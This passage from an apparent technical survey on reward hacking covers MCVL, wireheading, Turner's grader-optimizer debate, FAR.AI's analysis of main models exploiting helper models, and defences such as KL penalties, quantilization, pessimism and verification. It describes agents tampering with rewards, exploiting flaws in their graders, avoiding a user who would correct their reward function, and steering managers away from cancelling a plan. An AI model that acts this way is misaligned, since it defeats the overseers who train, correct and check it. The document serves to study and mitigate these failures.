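Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied the current-critic rule to training as well as to action. Their method, MCVL, wraps around a standard learner. When the agent observes a reward that differs noticeably from what its reward model predicts, the method copies the networks and trains them twice for the same number of steps, once with the new experience and once without it. It then scores the two resulting policies with the agent's present estimates, which it holds fixed:

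Σ_{t<n} γ^t · R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n · Q̂(s_n, a_n)

R̂ is the learned reward model, and Q̂ is the critic. The method discards new experience if the policy that learned from it scores lower.

Experiments with MCVL used four small gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a false source of reward. In one gridworld, the agent should push diamonds into place, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In a robot-arm task, the agent gets a one-time bonus of 50 if it keeps the arm in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The standard learners, DDQN and TD3, learned to collect the false rewards. Over 10 runs of each, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward.

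The standard learners also chose actions with their current networks, but they still ended up collecting the false rewards, because each false reward entered the training data and raised the critic's score for the behaviour that produced it. Keeping the critic fixed during a decision therefore does not prevent tampered rewards from changing later decisions.

The experiments relied on help that a real system may lack. MCVL needs initial experience without any false rewards. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected it in versions with the source of false rewards removed. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the false reward. In most experiments, they also scored the policies with the environment's true dynamics. For a gridworld with a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, they supplied a model without the illusion.

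The method also preserves the critic's errors. Suppose the company tries plan B and only 40 per cent of customers stay. An agent that learned from this result would switch to plan A. But the current critic scores A at 0.64 and B at 0.81, so by MCVL's test the switch makes the policy worse, and the method would discard the result. This is consistent with the researchers' guarantee that, if the current estimates are within ε of the true values, the method never rejects experience that would improve performance by more than 2ε. The critic overestimates plan B by 0.41, so 2ε is at least 0.82, while switching to A would gain only 0.22.

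### The proposer in language-model search

Language-model search programs often combine separate parts. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes actions, a learned model forecasts the state each would lead to, and StateFactory scores that state inside a Monte Carlo tree search. In a preliminary case study, the score rose steadily as the agent approached its target object, such as a CD. The outer loop follows the current-critic rule because it keeps the forecast state with the best score.

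The same may not hold for the language model that makes the proposals, because its behaviour comes from its own training, which may have involved other reward signals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites evidence that frontier models can perform weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. It also notes that reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, whereas the computer that stores the reward is part of the world in which a capable agent acts.

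A proposer that sought a high later reading could suggest plan C, but the loop would reject it at its score of 0.15. To get the plan chosen, the proposer would have to describe it so that the critic scored it above 0.81. If 1 per cent of its proposals succeeded in this, the loop would choose such a plan in about 8 per cent of cases with eight candidates and 63 per cent with 100. Selection makes plans that the critic overrates more common among those chosen than among those proposed, although the loop itself does not seek a high later reading.

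Selection can also undo the proposer's good judgement. Suppose the language model has read the explanation of plan B's score and now suggests B only one time in ten. With a single sample, the system picks B 10 per cent of the time. With eight, at least one sample is B 57 per cent of the time, and the loop then picks B because it scores 0.81. In this case, more search makes the system less responsive to what the language model has learned.

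The critic may be able to use the explanation if it is a general language model that reads the candidate along with other text, like the verifier Kwok and colleagues tested. Its score is then V̂(S, K). If that score were an accurate forecast given everything in K, the current-critic rule and the outcome rule would always choose the same plan. The rules differ only where the system has information that its critic doesn't use or misuses. A PRM trained on mathematical steps has no input for a fact about account managers, whereas a general language model might use it properly, partly, or not at all.

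### Whether the goal belongs to the system or a part of it

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes argues that an agent which learns a model, a critic and a reward predictor has a planner and a training procedure with different aims. The planner acts on what the learned critic rates highly, while the training procedure keeps adjusting the critic to match the rewards that arrive. He calls the two together a reward maximizer, but holds that the planner alone is generally trying to do something other than maximize the reward signal. He includes MuZero among such agents.

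In the retention example, the two levels can lead to different choices. Suppose training again moves a score halfway towards each new result. One year of plan B then lowers its score to about 0.61, and the search takes plan A from then on. If the company later tries plan C in a random experiment, C's score rises from 0.15 to 0.57. A second random try raises it to 0.78, the highest score. The search still applies the current-critic rule, but the system that includes the training has moved to the plan with the highest reading.

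Byrnes does not expect this to happen in every case, partly because training changes the critic only when a reward differs from its prediction. Suppose the critic's score is a weighted sum of two signs, "customers stayed" and "the reading is high", which have always appeared together and brought a reward of 1. If the critic first learned to predict the reward from the customers alone, its prediction is already right, so the weight on the reading stays at zero. A state with a high reading and no customers then scores 0. If the critic learned both signs at the same rate from the start, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the same state scores 0.5. In the second case, the planner pursues the reading to some degree, because the current critic gives it a positive weight.

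He calls this a weak wireheading drive, meaning that the agent wants a higher reward but also wants other things. With a strong one, it would want only a higher reward. A distilled policy has no critic to consult, so the question becomes what its network learned.

### Time horizon

An agent can choose actions for their effects well beyond the depth of its search. The company's model forecasts one month, but the critic scores that month by its consequences over a year. In general, a reward t steps away has a weight of γ^t, whether it falls inside the search tree or in the critic's estimate. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls to half after about 69 steps, even if the search looks only one step ahead. To shorten the horizon, the designers would have to change what the critic forecasts.

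The current-critic rule ranks later states, which can give an agent a reason to influence how its plans turn out. Suppose an agent starts plan B and searches again each month, and the managers are considering cancelling the plan. The current critic gives a lower score to states in which they cancel, so the search favours actions that make cancellation less likely.

The agent may also gain by protecting its critic. Everitt and colleagues show this in a gridworld where the agent's reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks than for diamonds, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that considers how a new reward function would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so its function gets corrected and it gathers diamonds. Ordinary tree search resembles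 the second agent, because it simulates all later moves with the same networks. A language-model agent could behave like the first if its forecasts included the replacement of its critic.

Rewarding an agent now for a forecast of later events gives it a much shorter horizon. Suppose the company trains the language model that proposes plans by rewarding it with the critic's score when it submits a plan. In the first sum from Everitt and colleagues, the last step m then comes right after submission, so the only remaining term is today's score. That score is a forecast about the coming year, but the reward does not depend on how the year goes. A model that learned to seek the reward would submit plan B, because it scores 0.81. It would gain nothing from plan C, whose high reading arrives too late, unless it could raise today's reading instead.

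Such a model submits the same plan that the current-critic rule picks, and the plan affects customers for a year in either case. The difference appears if the managers cancel plan B the next morning, because the model has already received its 0.81 and gains nothing by stopping them. A plan with distant consequences is therefore not evidence that the model that wrote it has any stake in them.

This holds only when no later rewards follow. Suppose the company asks for a new plan every month, uses the score reported by the scoring program as that month's reward, and trains the model on the yearly total. Submitting a plan like B every month would earn 12 × 0.81 ≈ 9.7. Submitting plan C in the first month would earn only 0.15 that month, but if the altered program then reported 0.99 for each of the other eleven months, the total would be about 11.0.

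## The dispute over agents built to satisfy an evaluator

An agent can seek high scores without interfering with the program that reports them. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), published several essays, the first with Garrett Baker. They argued against building agents that aim to have their plans rated highly. Turner calls the evaluator a *grader* and an agent of this kind a *grader-optimizer*. In a search program, the critic is the grader. Other researchers replied at length, and some doubted that his preferred alternative was any safer.

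### Turner's argument

Suppose a company wants an AI system that makes as many diamonds as possible. It builds a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor that proposes plans. Researchers often call finding a good enough grader *outer alignment*, and training an actor whose goal is high grades *inner alignment*. Turner assumes that inner alignment has succeeded and argues as follows.

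1. The actor wants the plan p with the highest Grader(p). It cares about diamonds only because plans that produce them often get high grades.
2. Every grader that people can build overrates some plans.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so an open-ended task offers plans that fool even a very good grader.
4. A plan that fools the grader gives this actor what it wants. The actor will therefore look for such plans, and it will find more of them as it becomes more capable.
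5. The design is safe only if the grader judges correctly every plan the actor could think of, which is an unreasonable thing to require.

With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. A grader that badly overrates one plan in a trillion still overrates 100 million of them.

Turner applies the argument to an unusually good grader, a group of enhanced humans who deliberate for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would yield over the next century. He expects that some sequence of actions would impair the reviewers' minds and make them return a huge number. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to alignment discussions, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan, and would return an error code if he still felt unsure. Turner answered that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would fail.

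He also thinks that simpler goals would not help, because a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would fail in the same way against a superintelligent actor. This suggests to him that the design is the problem. He was about 95 per cent confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

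This is the optimizer's curse in an extreme form. Turner makes the same objection to an agent that compares all possible plans by a fixed utility function and picks the one that scores highest. Neither objection involves tampering. The grader can be something the agent cannot tamper with, such as a purely mathematical function or the verdict Albert Einstein would have given after some thought. An agent that follows the current-critic rule can therefore still be a grader-optimizer.

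### Grades in training and grades as an aim

Turner accepts the use of grades in training but objects to trained agents whose own aim is to get a high grade. If designers reward a robot each time it touches a diamond, the reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot there. The trained robot may end up wanting diamonds, rewards or something else, depending on which computations the reward strengthened.

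Turner also accepts agents that evaluate their plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, and he would then welcome a plan that he mistakenly rated highly, even if it led to a dull day. Turner added this clarification in December 2022, after Steven Byrnes had taken him to be rejecting evaluation in general.

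Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares about what his mother would rate as hard work, and he predicts her ratings with a mental model of her. The two behave alike at first, and the mother has no reason to worry about either. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model slightly overrates time spent near him, and the second child drifts towards the gym. As this child grows more intelligent, he looks for stranger and stranger inputs to the model that raise the predicted rating.

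### An agent that holds the value itself

The second child illustrates Turner's alternative. He describes a value as a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who likes candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy they can see or planning a trip to the shop when hungry, and would still like candy after losing a few of them. Such a value does not have to give the right answer for every conceivable plan, because no part of the person searches for the plan that activates it most strongly.

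He describes in detail how this child might think. Before class, the child's friends start talking about a video game. The child predicts that the conversation will distract him during mathematics. He dislikes that prospect because he cares about working hard, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He never asks himself which plan he would later rate as the most hard-working.

An agent that can predict the effects of its own thinking has some protection against fooling itself. Suppose a diamond-making agent could spend the next hour imagining persuasive superintelligences until one convinced it that some plan would yield endless diamonds. The agent predicts that this would fool it and produce few diamonds, so it spends the hour on better ways to make them. A grader-optimizer in the same position has a reason to go ahead, because its goal is to be convinced.

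Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Designers could instead take a pretrained model, reward it for collecting diamonds and hope that it comes to value diamonds early in training. The agent would then have its own reasons to protect that value. Nobody has shown that training would produce this result.

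The alternative does not remove value errors. A commenter imagined the hard-working child reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would improve his concentration, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the child could make such a mistake, but argued that he would make fewer and milder ones because he would not be looking for them.

### Wrongly learned values

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that Turner had moved the risk elsewhere, because a capable AI system selects its plans strongly by some standard that may be slightly wrong. The mother who tries to instill hard work might get a child who values difficult challenges, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, the designers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced the pictures. Or the agent might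 learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz.

Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good results, just as people love their mothers for decades without an exactly correct version of that love. An agent with a strange reaction to one particular image, which it rarely sees, would probably achieve much the same in the long run. Shah thought this answer covered missing pieces of a value but not wrong ones. For example, an agent that has learned to favour pictures of diamonds uses all its intelligence to obtain pictures rather than diamonds.

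Charles Foster, another participant, distinguished how the finished agent makes decisions, which was Turner's subject, from how designers get an agent that decides that way, which is where values go wrong. The exchange had mixed the two questions. Designers who choose a grader-optimizer face the training problem too, since they may train the wrong grader or an actor that wants something else. Shah accepted the distinction but held that a comparison of the two designs has to include both questions.

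He also thought Turner had imagined a poor grader. A grader that sees only a finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, is easy to fool. A better one would see the reasoning behind the plan and the actor's training history, and would reject any plan to search for errors in the grader. Designers need the same oversight to instill a value, because without it they will reward the pictures of diamonds.

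Turner tried to sum up the disagreement as a set of difficulty ratings.

| Task | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood him |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent that aims at the grade | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Build an agent that holds a value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

Shah did not think this settled much, because he still had no clear definition of a grader-optimizer. Turner had published a rough program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, uses a generative model to propose five modifications, predicts the consequences of each, and adopts a modification if its "diamond shard" (the part that values diamonds) rates the result higher. This looked to Shah like an ordinary planner maximizing the output of a grader.

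Turner answered that the agent would be a grader-optimizer only if it valued high outputs from the diamond evaluator and its generative model produced modifications tuned to obtain them. On this account, the difference lies mostly in where the proposals come from, so two programs could run the same loop with the same scoring function and only one would exploit errors in that function.

### Who decides what counts as an error

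Byrnes pointed out that the agent judges for itself which plans would mislead it. If the programmer and the agent have slightly different concepts of a diamond, the agent may find an easy way to make something that only its own concept includes. The agent would consider this a clever new method, while the programmer would consider it an exploit. Byrnes argued that Turner's design seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer.

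Shah had a similar example. A diamond-making agent finds a process that saves a little energy but adds impurities. With a vast fleet of factories, even a 0.001 per cent saving is large, so the agent has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. In seeking efficiency, the agent tests the limits of its own concept of a diamond, much as an actor tests the limits of a grader.

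Turner replied that a difference in values is not the optimizer's curse. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child is not searching for the drinks they disagree about most. He seems right that the agent does not aim for disagreement, but this should not reassure the programmer much. In Byrnes's example, the agent's search still ends at the plans where its concept and the programmer's differ, if those plans are easier to carry out.

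Byrnes later proposed a distinction that resolved most of the disagreement. In one kind of agent, part of the algorithm lists plans and another part grades them. He thinks people work this way almost by definition, since they do what they feel motivated to do. In the other kind, the agent's model of the world also includes its own grader, and the plans that score well are those that make the grader output a high number. An example is a hedonist who looks for ways to feel pleased with his own thoughts. Turner found nothing to disagree with, because he had never meant to forbid the first kind.

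Byrnes also expects grader-optimization to fail catastrophically if people specify the grader directly instead of letting it develop as the range of plans grows, if the grader judges plans only by their final consequences, and if the search covers a great many highly unusual plans.

### Loyalty to an ideal

Vivek Hebbar suggested a way to make sense of an agent that distrusts its own evaluator. The agent's goal is an ideal utility function U, which it cannot compute, and its evaluator is only an estimate of U. If the evaluator is asked to rate the plan "compare a huge number of plans and carry out the one you rate highest", it gives a low rating because it predicts that the winner would probably be a plan it overrates. It would also approve its own replacement by a better estimate of U. This is close to the outcome rule, which treats a score as evidence about something else.

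If an agent of this kind used the earlier critic, which badly overrates one option in 1,000, it would stop searching before it was likely to find one of those options. To know when to stop, it would need records of how its highest-rated choices had turned out.

Turner doubted that people have an ideal of this kind behind their values, and thought that many ordinary learned influences explain the same behaviour. Dai did not know what his own ideal function was and could not say what it would mean to approximate it. He thought some plans would fool him, because he had done things he came to regret and had seen other people do obviously crazy things. Another commenter offered a simpler version, in which an agent compares how good a plan seemed beforehand with how good it proved to be. This comparison requires no ideal, but it helps only with mistakes the agent survives and recognizes.

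### Whether planning can be avoided

Some respondents accepted much of the argument but questioned what follows from it. Paul Christiano, who had proposed some of the methods that Turner criticized, wrote that planning may be too useful to give up. He argued that unless planning turns out to work poorly, or everyone can be persuaded to avoid it, researchers will have to learn how to get its benefits safely. Dai added that a system that avoids choosing the highest-scored plan might lose in economic competition to one that chooses it.

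Turner answered that he did not oppose planning, but thought it wasteful to compare every possible plan, because the agent then has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. He says that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that the habits of thought that produce them matter most.

Dai was not convinced that this makes people safe. He argued that humans are the best example of agents that hold values, and they regularly talk themselves into cults and ruinous ideologies even though each person searches only a little. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as one. In response, Turner raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but noted that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts.

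Christiano also questioned whether fooling a grader would lead to dangerous action. If the grader exists only inside the agent's planning, a plan can fool it without doing anything harmful in the world, and he saw no reason why fooling it should require an open-ended task. Turner replied that open-ended tasks are harder to grade because more can happen in them. For example, it is easier to design a real-life situation that manipulates a human judge than a video game position that does. Both points can be true. The failures that experimenters have measured in search programs were lost games, wrong answers and empty text, which are worse results but not dangerous in themselves.

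### When a helper gets exploited

FAR.AI, the organisation behind the work on Go, gave a more practical version of the concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many safety proposals use a *helper* model to train or check a *main* model that acts in the world. The risk that the main model exploits the helper depends on its incentive and ability to do so. The incentive is strong when the main model is trained to maximize the helper's output. The ability depends on computing power and on knowledge of the helper, which may be a rough idea of how it works, the chance to query it, or full access to its code and weights. The table gives FAR.AI's subjective ratings.

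| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned reward model supplies the training reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance helps people judge the main system's work | Medium | High | High |
| The main system learns by copying examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A model trained by imitation becomes stronger by putting questions to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
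| An auditing tool tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In FAR.AI's account, the optimizer attacking the helper may be a fairly stupid process, such as the gradient descent that trains the main system. FAR.AI's researchers had studied Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The whole purpose of such a program is to beat an opponent, and search ought to make attacks harder. At the time, the researchers gave a 20 per cent chance that developers would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that this would happen afterwards, and 35 per cent that it would never happen.

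An opponent of FAR.AI's view argued that a vulnerable helper mostly means that training needs more data, because developers can keep correcting the helper as the main system finds its errors. Han and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since retraining the critic prevented a collapse in accuracy, but their program could check each answer automatically. FAR.AI worried that a main system might find errors faster than people could supply corrections.

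### Which premises apply to search programs

Two of Turner's premises hold for existing Go programs and language-model search. Their critics overrate some situations, and FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The number of possible move sequences or solutions also grows exponentially with their length.

The premise that the actor wants a high grade does not fit programs like AlphaZero. Every node in AlphaZero's tree is a board position, so the search cannot represent misleading the critic. In Byrnes's terms, it grades plans without having the grader in its model of the world. AlphaZero resembles Turner's own sketch of an acceptable agent, which takes a few proposals from a learned model, predicts their consequences and keeps the one that scores best. But these programs lack the other half of his proposal, the ability to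 predict that more search will mislead them.

No existing program compares all possible plans. A limited search budget protects strongly against the critic's errors when the system selects once, among finished plans. Suppose a language model has a one-in-four chance of writing each step of a certain misleading 20-step solution, given the steps before it. It would write the whole solution about once in a trillion attempts, so best-of-160 would find it about once in 7 billion runs, however highly the critic rated it.

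The protection is much weaker when the critic's scores determine every step. Suppose a greedy search samples eight candidates at each of 20 steps, again 160 in total, and the critic always scores the misleading step highest when it appears. At least one of the eight is the misleading step 90 per cent of the time, so the search completes the whole misleading solution in about 12 per cent of runs. A vast space of plans can therefore matter even to a small search if the critic's errors form a path that the search can follow one step at a time.

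Turner's remark about proposals identifies what could bring such a system closer to the design he warns against. A language model trained only on human text does not produce proposals aimed at the critic. Training it on the critic's scores can change that, even if a high score never becomes the model's goal. This happened with Tiwari and colleagues' model, which produced empty answers.

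## Ways to keep search from exploiting value errors

Designers cannot remove every error from a critic, but they can change how a search uses the critic's scores. They can keep the choice close to the policy prior, pick at random among high-scoring options, lower uncertain scores, or test an option before using it.

### Staying near the policy prior

A program can subtract a penalty that grows as its choices move away from the prior. AlphaZero-style search already does nearly this, although its designers built the selection formula by hand for other reasons. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that its visit counts approximately solve the following problem:

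maximize over y: Σ_a q(a) · y(a) − λ_N · KL(π, y)

where KL(π, y) = Σ_a π(a) · ln( π(a) / y(a) ) and λ_N = c · √N / (A + N)

Here y is a set of probabilities for the actions, q(a) is the search's average score for action a, π is the prior, N is the number of simulations, A is the number of actions, and c is the exploration constant.

At the best y, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so q(a) + λ_N · π(a)/y(a) must be equal for all actions. If y(a) is the action's share of visits, (1 + n(a))/(A + N), this expression becomes the selection formula, q(a) + c · π(a) · √N/(1 + n(a)). The search always visits the action with the highest score under this formula, and the visit lowers that score, so the scores tend to level out. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) likewise describes the exact solution as the policy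 that equalizes them. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no visit share would end up further from it than (A − 1)/(A + N), which is about 0.004 for four actions and 800 simulations.

The penalty's weight λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With two actions and c = 1.25, it is 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800. A longer search therefore relies more on the critic and less on the prior, which helps only if the critic's scores are accurate enough.

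The direction of the KL divergence between the prior π and the search policy y also matters. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.99 and a correct score of 0.5, while a rare action has a prior of 0.01 and is worthless, but the critic scores it at 0.9. Given both scores, the exact solution with KL(π, y) puts 58 per cent of the probability on the rare action after 50 simulations. KL(π, y) penalizes taking probability away from familiar actions, and the penalty is about the same however rare the action that gains it. Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses KL(y, π), which penalizes adding probability to an action more heavily the rarer that action is. With the same weight on the divergence, KL(y, π) would put 10 per cent on the rare action.

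In an actual search, as in the earlier MuZero example, the prior protects against value errors mostly by keeping the search from trying the rare action, and this protection weakens as the search gets longer. If the rare action's score starts at 0, the search first tries it after about 1,800 simulations. If every leaf below it also scores 0.9, it becomes the most visited action after about 3,600 simulations.

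Grill and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's visit counts with the exact solution to the regularized policy optimization problem that the counts approximate. This beat AlphaZero's method on Atari games and control tasks, most clearly with few simulations. One reason they give is that a promising leaf changes the exact solution at once, whereas visit counts need many more simulations to reflect it. A leaf with an overestimated value would also affect the exact solution sooner.

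Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a penalty for language models whose strength does not depend on the amount of search. Their method approximates the distribution y that maximizes

E_y[score] − β · D(y, π), where D(y, π) = ½ · E_π[ (y/π − 1)² ]

D is the χ² divergence. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π(answer) · max(0, score − cutoff). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and N determines only how closely the program can approximate the distribution. In best-of-N, drawing more answers also makes the choice depend more on the critic.

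All these penalties make the program miss good options that have low probability under the prior. They also assume that the critic is most reliable near the prior, as He and colleagues found for MuZero's learned model.

### Choosing at random among the best options

*Quantilization* limits how far a score can raise an option's probability. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by score and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as a record of human behaviour. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

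The top fraction contains a share q of the base probability, so picking within it raises any option's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. If C(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that option a does and Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then

E_Q[C] = Σ_a Q(a) · C(a) ≤ Σ_a (D(a)/q) · C(a) = E_D[C] / q

Suppose an option drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster 1 time in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most 1 time in 100. The bound holds even if the critic ranks every disastrous option at the top, and the designers do not need to know which options are disastrous.

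A top-1-per-cent rule is stricter than a divergence limit of the same size. The top-1-per-cent quantilizer exactly meets each limit in the table below, but other rules that meet the same limit can be much more dangerous. The right-hand column gives the highest chance each limit allows for an outcome that has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the base distribution.

| Limit on the program's choices | Highest chance of the bad outcome |
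|---|---|
| KL(y, D) at most 4.6 | 57% |
| χ² divergence at most 49.5 | 10% |
| No option above 100 times its base probability | 1% |

Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under the last kind of limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that a rule that exceeds the limit for some option has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in that option. The same post warns against subtracting a penalty for rarity from each option's score and then picking the option with the highest result. Such a rule tends to pick the same option every time and has no guarantee of this kind, unless it chooses only among a limited number of samples, as best-of-N does.

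The limit sometimes reduces the average true value only slightly. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-1-per-cent quantilizer obtains an average true value of 1.9. Best-of-100, which has the same limit of 100, obtains 1.8, and best-of-1,000 obtains 2.3.

Choosing q is harder when the critic has rare, large errors. The next table uses the earlier critic that overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points.

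| Fraction q | Average score of the chosen option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.2% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q in quantilization seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. As q falls, the score keeps rising, while the true value rises and then drops to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the question of when an agent could learn the right cutoff from experience.

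The bound also assumes that the hidden effects are harms. If great successes balance disasters in the base distribution, its hidden effects can average zero, but the top fraction may contain the disasters without the successes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

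Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks by training agents to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a robot was meant to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. On all three tasks, these quantilizers did better at the intended goal than agents trained to maximize the score, which did badly. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car task and a pinball game. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it beat only the maximizers on all three.

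Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a result that supports a similar method for language models. They penalize a selection rule only when it makes some answers more than M times as likely as the language model does, so a quantilizer with q = 1/M incurs no penalty. They prove that their variant's performance does not decline as N grows, provided the reward model usually agrees with the true reward about which of two typical answers is better. They measure performance by *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer beats a typical one. Because win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly dull one equally as losses, the guarantee does little to rule out rare, severe harm.

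### When the familiar behaviour is unsafe

Penalties and quantilization both measure safety relative to the base distribution. If 2 per cent of that distribution's options are harmful, the upper bound on a top-1-per-cent quantilizer's probability of choosing a harmful option is 200 per cent. This bound gives no protection, because the entire top 1 per cent could be harmful.

The bound also applies only to a single choice. An agent that makes 100 choices, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, should expect about one disaster. Quantilizing every step of a ten-step plan with q = 0.5 can make a particular plan 1,024 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

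The base distribution may also be only an imitation of the behaviour that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the trusted person never takes a certain action but the imitator very rarely does, an agent can take that action while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

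Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and favours short ones. One explanation is that the person acts normally until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. Before that event, the records fit this explanation as well as the ordinary one. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the ordinary one. An agent that switches in this way therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its whole future. If Δ is 200, a limit of 0.02 bits per action over 10,000 actions would allow the switch.

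More records of safe behaviour barely help, because some simple event will nearly always be new. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty and found that the tuned model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They called the result bad but not catastrophic and acknowledged that systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that it gives no probability to actions the person it imitates would never take. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

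### Marking down uncertain scores

Pessimism replaces each score with a lower confidence bound, a value that the option's true worth is unlikely to fall below:

L(a) = V̂(a) − λ · u(a)

Here u(a) estimates the critic's uncertainty about option a, and λ sets how cautious the program is. Suppose every score lies within λ · u(a) of the true value. If w is the option with the highest lower bound and b is the best option, then

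V(w) ≥ L(w) ≥ L(b) ≥ V(b) − 2λ · u(b)

A program can subtract from each option's estimated value a margin at least as large as the critic's error, then choose the option with the highest result. Its choice is then worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's margin, even if the critic is very wrong about other options. For example, if the margin is 0.1 for the best option and 10 for unfamiliar ones, the program loses at most 0.2. The drawback is that it passes over good options about which the critic is unsure.

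A common way to estimate u(a) is with an *ensemble*, a group of critics trained separately. Suppose three critics score option A at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and option B at 0.5, 1.0 and 6.0. B has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves A at 1.9 and B below zero. Using each option's lowest score also favours A. Three critics take about three times as much computation as one. The "caution" penalty that Yu and colleagues tested needs only one extra network and about as much computation as the reward model.

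Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. In the customer-retention example, five critics trained on the company's misleading records would all score plan B, the account managers, well above plan A. Because the critics agree, the margin would be small, and the program would choose B. Training more critics on the same records would not change this.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward-model ensembles using human preference data. In some ensembles the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the final training on preferences, while in others they were also pretrained separately. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several real exploits still worked. Separate pretraining can make the members' errors less alike, but it does not help where the data lead every member to the same error. KataGo's original networks and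 a Go program with a different architecture both misjudged encircled groups, so an ensemble of such networks would probably misjudge them too.

### Checking the option itself

If a search program can test options directly, overrating one leads to a wasted test instead of a bad choice. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while a test suite for code can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover. If checks take little compute, the program can test every candidate. Otherwise, it can use the critic's scores to choose which candidates to test first.

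Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the cheapest way to do this. Generating and scoring an answer costs c_gen, checking one costs c_check, and h(r) is the probability that an answer with score r passes. If h is known, the best rule is to check an answer when h(r) is above a threshold τ, which solves

c_check · E[ max(h(r) − τ, 0) ] = τ · c_gen

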